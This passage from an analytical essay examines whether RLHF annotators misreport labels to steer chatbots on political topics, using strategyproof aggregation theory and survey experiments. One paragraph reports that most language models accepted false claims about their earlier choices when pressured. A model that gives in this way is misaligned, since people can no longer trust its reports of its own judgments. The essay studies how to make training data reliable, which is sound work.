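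The staff who write test items to check annotators have to agree on the correct labels. Clear cases will be the easiest to write, such as a text that explains how to build a bomb. If the staff can't agree on how to label an answer that mentions voters who blame immigrants for crime, they will probably leave it out. Annotators will soon learn that nobody checks such items, even though these are the ones where their politics matter most. Before the developer can include them, it has to decide what its policy on them is, and a payment scheme can't settle that.

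Checking annotators against a known answer also makes sense only for some goals. If the developer wants to know which answer an annotator prefers, the correct label is her own preference. Staff who mark it wrong are replacing it with theirs, and if she wants to keep the job, she will start giving the answers they want. If the developer wants to know what people would value on reflection, staff can check only the factual parts of her answer.

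Even under a written policy, test items reward annotators for predicting the staff's verdict rather than for reading the policy correctly. Miller and colleagues mention a related problem, "Yes Men", who say what they think the boss will say. Suppose the guidelines allow the immigration answer, but a careless staff member marked it "harmful" in the test. An annotator who reads the guidelines correctly and guesses what the staff member did will earn more by marking it "harmful" too. The developer can reduce this problem by letting annotators dispute test items and paying them when they are right.

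## Why manipulation-resistant aggregation does not settle it either

A developer that can't pay annotators enough to be honest could instead choose a strategyproof aggregation rule, under which no annotator can get a result she likes better by misreporting. Such a rule needs no bonuses and no verified answers. It also doesn't require annotators to trust each other, because honesty is a best strategy whatever the others report.

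### The mean and the median

Suppose five annotators each report how permissive a chatbot should be about immigration, on a scale from 0 (refuse every question) to 10 (answer anything). They want 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the developer takes the mean, honest reports give 4.8. The annotator who wants 7 can report 10 instead, which raises the mean to 5.4.

The others can exaggerate too. If everyone pushes the mean toward the level they want as far as the scale allows, the reports become 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. The mean is then 5, close to where it started, but the developer no longer knows what four of the five annotators wanted. Businesses have the same problem. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that store managers at the clothing company Zara, which used their requests to forecast demand, often inflated those requests when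 popular items were scarce.

If the developer takes the median instead, honest reports give 5. The annotator who wants 7 can't raise the median by reporting 10, because the middle report is still 5. If she reports 3, the median falls to 4, which is further from what she wants. None of the others can gain by lying either.

The median has this property when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each annotator has a favorite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it on either side. Under Huang and colleagues' method, which reduces to the median when the task is to choose a single number, no group of annotators can change its reports together so that some members gain and none loses.

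The median can be less accurate than the mean, though, if a developer wants to minimize the sum of the squared distances between the chosen level and the levels annotators want. The mean always minimizes this sum. In the example, the sum is 14.8 for the mean and 15 for the median, a trivial difference. But if 51 of 100 annotators want 0 and 49 want 10, the median is 0 and the sum is 4,900, compared with 2,499 for the mean.

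Huang and colleagues call this ratio the price of strategyproofness. For a single number, the median's total is never more than twice the mean's. For a formula with $d$ adjustable coefficients, they prove that the best deterministic strategyproof method can be $d+1$ times worse than ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting such a formula, or 21 times worse with 20 coefficients. They also point out that a rule ignoring every report is strategyproof, so the property alone doesn't make a rule useful.

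People respond to these incentives, but not always. Huang and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Perote and others (2015) that found more misreporting under least squares than under a strategyproof alternative. But *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that participants in earlier experiments sometimes misreported even when a rule gave them no reason to. A developer that switches to the median can expect less misreporting, but probably won't eliminate it.

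### One strategic annotator

Most preference labels are comparisons between answers, not numbers on a scale. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who define misreporting as labeling by a reward function other than one's own, study what a strategic annotator can achieve with comparisons. In their model, annotator $i$ values a trained model $\pi$ at

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[ r_i(s, \pi(s)) \right]$$

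where $s$ is a prompt, $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, and $r_i$ is her private reward function. $J_i$ is therefore the average score she would give the model's answers. A training method is strategyproof if she can't raise this average by labeling as though she had a different reward function, whatever the others do. The developer wants the model with the highest social welfare, the mean of $J_i$ across all annotators.

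The researchers assume that each reward function is a weighted sum of known features of an answer. They find that annotators can manipulate two recent methods for training on conflicting preferences, one that maximizes social welfare and one that maximizes the welfare of the worst-off annotator.

Their example for the first method uses only two annotators and two answers. Suppose the first annotator cares only about how fully an answer presents the case for immigration, and the second only about how fully it presents the case for restriction. An even-handed answer scores 0.5 on each feature. A one-sided answer scores 0.75 on the case for immigration and 0 on the case for restriction.

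| | Even-handed answer | One-sided answer |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the first annotator | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to the second annotator | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first annotator lies | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first annotator doesn't mind reading the case for restriction at all, but she lies by labeling as though she disliked it as much as she likes the case for immigration. The developer then estimates that the even-handed answer is worth nothing to her, so the one-sided answer wins and she gains 0.25.

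Even with more annotators, a single liar can eliminate almost all social welfare in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues imagine that all annotators but one like the same answer. The remaining annotator slightly prefers another answer, which is worthless to the others but has a lot of some feature nobody cares about, such as headings. If she labels as though she cared enormously about headings, the method chooses her answer.

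That example gives the liar a lot of power, because she can claim a preference as intense as all the other annotators' true preferences combined. If the developer scaled everyone's preferences to the same intensity, she couldn't outweigh 99 colleagues this way. She also needs to know what the others want and which features the method uses. The result shows that a developer can't rule out this kind of manipulation, but it doesn't show that one annotator is likely to succeed at it.

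### What strategyproof training costs

An obvious response is to use a strategyproof training method. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every such method does badly in some cases. With $k$ annotators, and with rewards scaled so that the best model has a social welfare of about 1, the worst-case loss is at least

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

In the worst case, a strategyproof method with $k$ annotators achieves at most $1/k$ of the possible welfare, even with unlimited data. The loss is then at least 80% of the possible welfare for five annotators and 99% for 100.

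The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) confirmed a conjecture that every significant voting system without an element of chance is open to strategic voting, and Mark Satterthwaite published his own proof in 1975. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* explains that the theorem covers rules that choose one winner from three or more alternatives and place no restrictions on voters' preferences. Any such rule can be manipulated unless one fixed voter always gets her favorite or some alternative can never win. Dietrich and List's result about linked questions, described earlier, has a similar form.

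Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the model's possible answers as candidates, so a strategyproof training method would also give a strategyproof voting rule. Such a method might always follow the same annotator. Suppose there are five annotators. The one it follows likes answer A best and answer B almost as much, while the other four like B best and A least. The method returns A, which is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others. B would have been worth almost 5 in total, so the method achieves about a fifth of the possible welfare.

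The other possibility is that the method only ever chooses between two fixed answers, even if everyone wants a third and finds those two nearly worthless.

Adding chance doesn't avoid the loss. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extended Gibbard's analysis to rules such as drawing one voter at random. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a related theorem, under which every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over rules that either follow one voter or choose between only two alternatives. Suppose five annotators each have a different favorite, but all have the even-handed answer as a close second choice. Drawing an annotator at random and using her favorite pleases one person, when the even-handed answer would have pleased all five almost as much.

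The median on the permissiveness scale doesn't violate the theorem, because single-peaked preferences are restricted. For example, nobody who wants a 7 prefers a 2 to a 5.

### The pessimistic median

To limit manipulation without such a large loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and use a median. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's labels most probable.)

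1. Software estimates how much weight each annotator places on each feature, using only her own comparisons.
2. It works out a range of weights that are plausible given her labels.
3. For each feature, it finds the medians that are possible if everyone's weights lie somewhere in their ranges.
4. It chooses the model that does best under the least favorable of these medians. This makes the method pessimistic.

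The method assumes that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's average behavior independently. Only the sign of each median weight then matters. The model should have as much of a feature as possible if its median weight is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. An annotator who likes a feature gains nothing by exaggerating how much she likes it, because her weight is already positive.

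This assumption removes a lot of the conflict that gives annotators a reason to lie. In the example with two annotators, the developer could give the case for immigration a score of 0.75 and the case for restriction a score of 0.5, and both annotators would like the result at least as much as either original answer. But in a real answer of limited length, more space for one side usually means less for the other.

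Even when the assumption holds, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can change the sign of a median. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the upper bound on what an annotator can gain by lying is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons each annotator labels, so quadrupling $n$ halves the bound. The bound is also higher if her comparisons cover the model's possible behaviors poorly.

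The method's welfare loss has an upper limit that grows with

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

again leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and coverage. Adding annotators shrinks the first term but increases the second. If the developer doubles the number of annotators, each one has to label four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing. This is an upper limit, so the actual loss could be much smaller, but it offers little reassurance to a developer with thousands of contractors who each label a few hundred items.

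The first term also depends on the median weight being close to the mean weight when there are many annotators. This can fail when opinions are lopsided, although Kleine Buening and colleagues present it as a general result. In the earlier Pell Grant example, customers gain 1.2 points on average when the grant is mentioned, but the median customer loses a point, so the method would leave the grant out however many annotators there were.

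### Ignoring how strongly people feel

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider family of strategyproof rules. For each pair of answers the model might have to choose between, the developer records only which one each annotator prefers. The developer can then use any rule that always follows a unanimous preference and never makes the model less likely to give an answer when more annotators prefer it. Annotators can't exaggerate, because the rule doesn't use the strength of their preferences.

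One such rule draws an annotator at random for each question and follows her preference. A single model that varies its answers can match this lottery's average results, or at least come as close as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each annotator.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof if annotators always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match the questions the finished model will face. Their result differs from the earlier Borda example, in which two annotators helped their favorite answer by falsely ranking a refusal above the even-handed one, because the two assume different behavior from the trained model. In the Borda example, the model always gives the answer with the highest score, so a lie about one pair can change which answer wins overall. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the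 model chooses between two answers at a time, and that more support for an answer only makes the model more likely to give it. A lie then has the same average effect on the liar as making one of those choices worse for her. Because post-training pushes models toward high-scoring answers, the Borda example may be the better guide to practice.

Drawing annotators at random also has a drawback, because it ignores how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this method can lose almost all the possible welfare when a few people care intensely and a large majority leans slightly the other way, much as in the Pell Grant case. They then tested it on choices about kidney allocation, food donations, unavoidable car crashes and chatbot answers, with 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data. It lost only a limited share of the possible welfare in all four datasets. This is encouraging,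 but the researchers estimated preferences from choices between pairs, and someone who chooses very consistently doesn't necessarily care very much.

### Being honest about what?

All these results count annotators as honest if they report how permissive they want the chatbot to be. But suppose the developer asks a different question on the same scale: "How permissive does our written policy require the chatbot to be?" All five annotators read the policy as requiring 3. They still want 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and they care more about how the chatbot behaves than about answering correctly.

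If the developer takes the median, each annotator's best strategy is still to report the level she wants. If all five do so, the result is 5, although they all believe the policy requires 3. They have all misreported, even though the median is strategyproof for the original question.

If all five reported 3, no single annotator could change the median by lying. But the annotator who wants 7 risks nothing by reporting 7, and sometimes it helps her. If the other four reported 3, 3, 7 and 7, for example, reporting 7 instead of 3 would move the median from 3 to 7. She has no reason to report her reading of the policy except conscience or some penalty outside the aggregation rule.

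A better rule for combining reports couldn't solve this problem. Suppose an annotator thinks the policy requires a 3 but wants the result to be 7. She then rereads the policy and decides that it requires a 4, but she still wants 7. She values every possible result as she did before, so the report that serves her best hasn't changed either. A rule can make her honest reading the best report in both cases only if she doesn't care whether she reports 3 or 4. To learn how such annotators read the policy, the developer needs something else, such as test items they could be fired for getting wrong.

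Gibbard's 1973 proof helps explain why the same rule can be strategyproof for one question and not for another. It uses game forms, which specify what people can do and what outcome follows, but not what they want. Vlek points out in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides on the proof, that a game form doesn't specify an honest strategy either. It only makes sense to talk about manipulation once someone has specified which action honestly represents each possible preference.

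Asking five people for numbers and returning the middle one is a game form, and whether it is strategyproof depends on what counts as an honest number. It is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences if each person is meant to report the level she wants, but people can manipulate it if they are meant to report the level they think the policy requires. The developer chooses between these definitions when it writes the question, before any theorem applies.

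Kleine Buening and colleagues treat annotators' own preferences as the truth and assume that the annotators represent the population whose preferences the model should match. They therefore measure damage as a loss in the annotators' average welfare. That is the wrong measure for a developer with a written policy, because a model could please every annotator and still break the policy.

The median is also the wrong measure if the annotators are unrepresentative. Suppose two more people join the original five and honestly report that they want 10. The median rises from 5 to 6. A strategyproof rule would not prevent an activist group from getting the chatbot it wants this way, because the group could recruit annotators without asking any of them to lie.

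The median is no better at identifying what people would value on reflection. If all five annotators would want 3 after learning about a harm they had overlooked, the median of their current labels is still 5. Other aggregation rules can't fix this either, because the labels don't contain the missing information.

An and Du list among the field's open problems who should choose the properties of a learned voting rule and how others could contest that choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should decide how much weight each annotator gets. They point out that ordinary RLHF already sets these weights implicitly, through the choice of who labels the data.

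### When limiting exaggeration is enough

A developer could reply that it only wants an aggregation rule to stop people from exaggerating, and never expected it to define the truth. The median is good at this. With five annotators and a scale from 0 to 10, one annotator can move the mean by up to two points. If the other four report 2, 4, 5 and 6, she can only move the median between 4 and 5.

Manipulation-resistant aggregation may be enough if the developer wants to learn preferences, the annotators represent the right population, the possible answers fit on a single scale, and no minority cares far more than everyone else. Annotators also need to have real preferences to report, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should check this before choosing an aggregation rule.

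The median can also help with a written policy, as long as most annotators apply it sincerely. Suppose three annotators correctly report that the policy requires 3, and two partisans report 10. The mean is 5.8, but the median is 3. If the three sincere annotators read the policy slightly differently and report 2, 3 and 4, the median is 4 and the mean is still 5.8. The partisans still have a reason to lie, but with a sincere majority they cannot move the median outside the range of sincere answers.

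The median's protection disappears on any topic where partisans are the majority, and the developer may not know which topics those are. The median also requires several reports on the same question, so it can't help a developer with only one label per comparison, as in most public preference datasets. For yes-or-no labels from an odd number of annotators, the median is the majority label, so a developer that already takes a majority vote on each item would gain nothing by switching.

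## What data and experiments can show about an annotator's motive

Payment schemes and aggregation rules are meant to make lying pointless. A developer could also try to detect lies, either in existing labels or through an experiment. But an annotator who marks an even-handed answer about immigration "harmful" leaves the same record whether or not she believes the label. A useful test therefore needs a situation in which sincere and strategic annotators would behave differently.

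### Asking the same question twice

The simplest check is to give annotators the same item again. Someone who clicked at random, or who had no opinion, will often answer differently the second time.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. People scored chatbot answers in PRISM and rated the harmfulness of user requests in PluriHarms, both on a 100-point scale. The researchers called a pair of ratings inconsistent if one person scored two similar items at least 15 points apart. They found this in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

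The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. The other three pairs are better evidence because both prompts have the same meaning. In those pairs, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

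PRISM also contained 44 cases in which an annotator gave clearly different scores to the same exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 to the annotator having no real opinion. For example, one annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They attributed another 14 to opinions formed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The annotator may have found the answer balanced the first time and evasive the second. These classifications rest largely on the topic of the exchange, so they are educated guesses about what annotators were thinking.

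In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is not just random noise that averages out. Some of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be mechanical, though, because a person who rates almost everything 100 has little opportunity to contradict herself.

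Consistent labels can't show whether an annotator is sincere or strategic. An annotator who sincerely thinks it is harmful to treat immigration restriction as respectable will probably mark answers that do so "harmful" every time. So will an annotator who doesn't think so but has decided to reject all such answers. The strategic annotator may even be more consistent, since she only has to recognize the topic.

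Filtering out inconsistent annotators can give strategic ones more influence. Suppose 75 of 100 annotators are undecided and mark an answer "harmful" 40% of the time, 10 sincerely mark it "not harmful" every time, and 15 strategically mark it "harmful" every time. Together they mark it "harmful" 45% of the time. If the developer removes the undecided annotators, that share rises to 60%, because 15 of the remaining 25 annotators are strategic.

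A developer could make the check more direct by reversing the politics of an item. For example, it might write two answers with the same structure and tone, one insulting immigrants and the other insulting people who oppose immigration. Under a policy against insulting groups, an annotator who flags only one of them has made an error. But she may sincerely not see the other answer as insulting, so even a clear double standard doesn't prove that she is lying.

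### Asking annotators to explain themselves

Many labeling forms have a box for reasons, but *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a good reason not to put much trust in what people write there as evidence of why they chose a label. The study uses a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps what someone chose for what they rejected and then asks them to justify the choice.

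Wu had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers. Right after four of each person's choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it, and asked why it was better. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. The participant then praised the swapped answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

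Some participants noticed more than they reported. Nine never objected during the task but later described the swap in a questionnaire. Others reported nothing odd but gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Still, the explanations people wrote after unnoticed swaps were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as much time to write, so a developer reading them would have had little basis for telling the two apart.

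If people can fluently defend a choice they never made, a fluent defense of a label is weak evidence of what produced it. A sincere annotator may give a reason that had nothing to do with her decision, and a strategic annotator can write "this insults immigrants" as easily as anyone else.

The result may be weaker for political items. Wu cites earlier work on moral attitudes in which people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps, and someone who feels strongly about immigration would probably notice if the form showed the wrong answer as hers. But noticing would only show that she cares which answer wins, which is true of both sincere and manipulative annotators.

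AI graders are no more reliable at reporting their own choices. Wu also calmly told fifteen language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost always objected. But when DeepSeek-R1 could see only its earlier verdict and not its reasoning, it accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. Most models gave in when explicitly pressured to abandon a choice they had reported correctly, with a median acceptance rate of 91% among the thirteen that had a clean test.

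Nor will a developer necessarily see the damage from false labels when it tests its reward model. Wu trained reward models on preference data after randomly reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive, and halved once about 16% of labels were wrong. (For the larger model, it took about 33%.)

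Errors on close comparisons did more harm than random ones. Reversing 30% of labels changed the smaller model's preference on 40% of pairs when the reversals fell on the closest comparisons, but on only 23% when they fell on the clearest. An annotator who misreports only when she could plausibly claim to be honest would concentrate her lies on the close comparisons.

### Comparing labels with annotators' politics

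If annotators' labels follow their politics, a developer may suspect them of using the labels to promote those politics. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is well suited to looking for such patterns because the same 100 people rated all 150 prompts and the study collected detailed information about the raters. They rated each prompt from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather, to 100, illustrated by a request for help trafficking children. Their instructions were to rely on their own values for ratings in between.

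Li and colleagues then used regressions to estimate how much of the variation in ratings different factors accounted for. Annotators' traits alone accounted for 2.3%, and combinations of traits for 6.9%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved self-harm or crime, accounted for 27.3%. Liberal, male and more educated annotators gave somewhat lower harm ratings, while those with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones. Political differences were larger among annotators with more of that experience.

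So politics had a small but detectable overall effect in PluriHarms, though it could still have had a large effect on a few subjects. If politics moved ratings by 30 points on 10 of the 150 prompts and had no effect on the rest, the average shift would be only two points. PluriHarms also covers many kinds of harm, so it isn't a good guide to how partisans label answers about immigration.

In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States to identify a party's position from a single sentence, on topics that included immigration. Some sentences were clear, such as one in which Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult. Others were vague, such as "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders", which strictly speaking takes no position. Half the respondents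 saw "X" in place of the party's name.

The distance between a respondent's politics and the party's made practically no difference to whether she identified its position correctly. On the vague sentences, Dutch respondents far from the party did about ten percentage points better than those close to it under a strict scoring rule, while distant American respondents did about five points worse under a looser rule. Hiding the party's name didn't reduce the effect of ideology in either country.

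These results only weakly support the view that people's politics matter more when a text leaves room for interpretation. They provide little evidence about opinions on harm, because respondents were reporting what somebody else thought.

Even a large correlation between annotators' labels and their ideology would not reveal a motive. Suppose 60% of left-wing annotators and 30% of right-wing annotators mark the immigration answer "harmful". They may all be sincere and simply disagree. Or perhaps only 30% of each group believe the answer is harmful, and three in seven of the left-wing annotators who don't believe it are lying. Both explanations produce the same percentages. People's politics shape both what they believe and what they want a chatbot to do, so we should expect a correlation in either case.

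### Asking what other people would say

Another approach is to ask each annotator for her own answer and her guess about everyone else's. Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024) tested this in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* with 1,590 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants rated, from 0 to 1, how far each of several short political statements met a definition of an argument. They were supposed to disregard whether they agreed with the statement. Then they predicted the average rating.

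The researchers chose statements on which the parties had disagreed in a pilot study. The table gives the median answers from the larger of their two experiments, in which participants predicted the average for a group that was half Democrats and half Republicans.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rating of Democratic arguments | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Predicted average for Democratic arguments | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
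| Own rating of Republican arguments | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Predicted average for Republican arguments | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The partisan gap almost vanished. With fewer than 19 annotators per statement, the annotators' predictions came closer to the population's average rating than their own ratings did. This could be very useful to a developer who wants to know what a mixed population thinks but can afford only a few annotators.

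The two parties' predictions agreed, but they were not especially accurate. The real average for the Democratic arguments was close to 0.7, well above what either party predicted. In the second experiment, participants made separate predictions for each party and overestimated how partisan Republicans would be.

These results also don't show that participants' own ratings were insincere. The two groups gave similar predictions partly because they were estimating the same thing, the average of a group that the researchers had described to them. A Democrat can honestly find a statement convincing as an argument and know that many Republicans won't. Asking her for a prediction collects different information in place of her own judgment.

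Asking annotators to predict others' labels might help a little in identifying motive, if the developer also keeps the annotators' own labels. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, and the Bayesian truth serum relies on this tendency. So annotators who sincerely find the immigration answer harmful should, on average, expect more agreement than those who only pretend to. Suppose one group of annotators who mark the answer "harmful" predicts that 40% of others will do the same, and another group predicts 15%. The second group might contain more liars, or it might contain honest people who know that their views are unusual. A strategic annotator who understood the test could also inflate her prediction.

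### Paying for accuracy

Political scientists face a closely related problem when they survey Americans about the economy. Supporters of the president's party tend to give more positive answers to factual questions than opponents do. They may believe those answers, or they may be giving them to show support for their party, which researchers call expressive responding.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested whether Democrats and Republicans really disagree about facts by paying some respondents for correct answers. Small payments cut the gap between the parties' answers by more than half, and paying for "don't know" as well cut it by about 80%. The second payment matters because a person with no idea of the answer loses little by guessing in her party's favor. If a correct answer earns a dollar and "don't know" earns 30 cents, someone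 who is less than 30% sure of her best guess earns more on average by choosing "don't know". Bullock and colleagues concluded that the parties' apparent disagreement about facts may be more illusory than real.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot Be Serious*, also found that payments reduced partisan differences in reports about the economy, as did an on-screen appeal to answer accurately. They suggest that many partisans treat such questions as requests for their opinion unless prompted otherwise. If so, the unprompted respondents were sincerely answering a different question from the one the researchers meant, as an annotator does when she takes "harmful" to mean bad for society.

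These results are also hard to interpret because a researcher who pays for correct answers has to decide which answers are correct, so respondents earn most by guessing what the researcher thinks. Someone who believes that the official unemployment figures are faked may still know them, and may report them for a dollar without changing her mind. In that case, her unpaid answer was the sincere one. The smaller gap could therefore mean that payment led people to report their real beliefs or to hide them. It probably did some of each, and the size of the drop doesn't show how much of each.

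Later studies differ on how common expressive responding is, partly because they cover different topics. Berinsky (2018), in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?*, used several methods to look for it in people's endorsements of political rumors and found very little. Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, found some in answers that were hard to explain any other way. They showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which showed more people. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but 15% of Trump voters picked the other photograph, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters.

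The results of paying annotators for accuracy would be harder to interpret than those of either kind of survey. As with test items, annotators would earn most by matching the developer's staff, so paid labels would move toward the staff's opinion whether the unpaid ones were lies or honest dissent. In the experiment by Jakobsen and colleagues, a bonus for accurate predictions made no noteworthy difference. But the bonus didn't depend on people's own ratings, so this result doesn't show that those ratings were sincere.

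The photograph test is easier to adapt. A developer could ask a few questions that anyone can check, such as whether the immigration answer mentions wages or recommends a policy. If an annotator gets these right on every subject except immigration, and her mistakes there always favor the same side, lying becomes a much better explanation. The questions would have to be very plain, since Balagopalan and colleagues found that people's factual answers can differ from their verdicts under a rule for reasons unrelated to politics. The test would miss a careful partisan, who would answer the plain questions truthfully and lie only when asked whether an answer is harmful.

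### Changing how much a label counts

The most informative test would hold the item and the question fixed and change only the annotator's influence on the model, which is $\Delta$ in the earlier condition for lying to benefit the annotator, $V \cdot \Delta > L$. An annotator who is trying to steer the model has a reason to change her label when it counts for more, while one who is reporting what she believes does not.

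It could work like this:

1. The developer randomly divides annotators into two groups.
2. It tells one group that each of their labels will have a large influence on the model, and the other that theirs will have hardly any. Both statements should be true, which the developer can ensure by weighting the labels accordingly.
3. Both groups label the same answers, some about immigration and some about subjects with no political charge.
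4. The developer compares how often each group chooses "harmful".

The uncontroversial items are there because people may read more carefully when their labels matter more. If $h$ is the share of labels that are "harmful", the quantity of interest is

$$D = \left(h^{\text{immigration}}_{\text{high}} - h^{\text{immigration}}_{\text{low}}\right) - \left(h^{\text{other}}_{\text{high}} - h^{\text{other}}_{\text{low}}\right)$$

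Suppose high influence raises the share from 36% to 48% on immigration and from 20% to 22% on everything else. Then $D$ is 10 percentage points. The developer should calculate $D$ separately for annotators with opposite politics, since shifts in opposite directions could otherwise cancel out.

A shift that large would be fairly easy to detect. If each person labeled one immigration answer, about 260 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 36% to 48%. Detecting a rise from 36% to 37% with the same probability would take more than 36,000 people per group. The test also works far better for groups than for individuals, because nobody can label the same item for the first time under both conditions.

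No well-known published experiment appears to do this with value-laden labels, though a company could have run one privately. The closest is an experiment with money in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022). Participants made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points with a partner. One option was usually better for the person choosing. An algorithm trained on these choices then made a 31st choice, which determined half of the payoff. The researchers varied how much of the training data came from each participant.

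| Participant's share of the training data | Whom the algorithm's choice affected | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | The participant's own pair | 70.3% |
| 100% | A different pair | 70.9% |
| 50% | Both pairs | 77.3% |
| 1% | The participant's own pair | 79.2% |

People who supplied all the data for their own pair were significantly less selfish than those who supplied 1% or half of it. How much influence people had on a training set therefore seemed to change what they put into it. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because only 29 to 34 people made choices in each group.

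But participants didn't respond as if they were calculating $V \cdot \Delta$. Sharing control with one other person made a considerable difference, but cutting a participant's share from 50% to 1% made little. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that people responded to how responsible they felt, and that sharing control gave them an excuse to be selfish. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) kept this explanation when they published the study in the *European Economic Review*.

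If that is right, the answers people give when they have little influence are not necessarily the honest ones. An annotator may mark a borderline answer "not harmful" without much thought when her label barely counts, but "harmful" after more thought when it counts a lot. The control items would detect general carelessness, but not a sense of responsibility she feels only about immigration. As in the ultimatum game, none of the choices could be a lie.

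The ultimatum-game experiments by Treiman and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of influence over an AI, since participants received the same range of offers whether or not they were training one. But only the training group saw a picture of a webcam with a note that the AI would learn from the offer, so some of the difference between the groups may have come from feeling watched. A cleaner test would show everyone the same screen except for the stated influence.

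The test also makes sense only for a question whose true answer doesn't depend on what the developer does with the label, such as whether a text insults a group. In the cliff road case, a sincere annotator's choice did depend on how the developer would use the label. Even with a suitable question, an annotator with a lot of influence may convince herself that a text is insulting.

A label that doesn't change is also ambiguous. The annotator may be sincere, or she may not believe what the developer told her about her influence. She may care so much about immigration that she would lie for even a tiny influence on the model. She may also be answering to express loyalty to her side, like the people who picked the wrong photograph, rather than to affect the model.

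Experimenters could avoid some of these problems by giving participants a stake in the result instead of looking for annotators who already have one. They might pay half the participants if the trained model becomes stricter about immigration, and the other half if it becomes more permissive. Random assignment would spread political convictions evenly between the two halves, so a systematic difference in their labels would have to come from the payments. The experiment would show whether people misreport when they have an incentive to, and how large the incentive has to be, but not how many annotators misreport out of conviction.

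### When the motive is known

Suppose one of these tests identified every strategic annotator, and 30 of 100 annotators marked the immigration answer "harmful", 12 as a tactic and 18 because they believed it. If the written policy allows the answer, all 30 labels are wrong, and removing the 12 tactical ones still leaves 18 errors. If the policy prohibits the answer, the 12 tactical labels are correct, though given for a bad reason, and removing them makes the data less accurate.

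A developer studying preferences would have good reason to distrust the 12 labels, but removing the annotators who gave them could leave a panel that no longer represents the population, because they are likely to be among those who care most about how chatbots discuss immigration. The developer would do better to ask them again in a way that gives them less to gain from lying.

The 12 labels are poor evidence of what people would value on reflection. The other 18 are sincere, but they may still be wrong.

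The PluriHarms results have the same gap. The ratings alone can't show whether leaving out the inconsistent annotators made the majority verdicts better or worse. It may have made them worse for a developer who wants to know what the whole group thinks, because it removed the group's less decided members.
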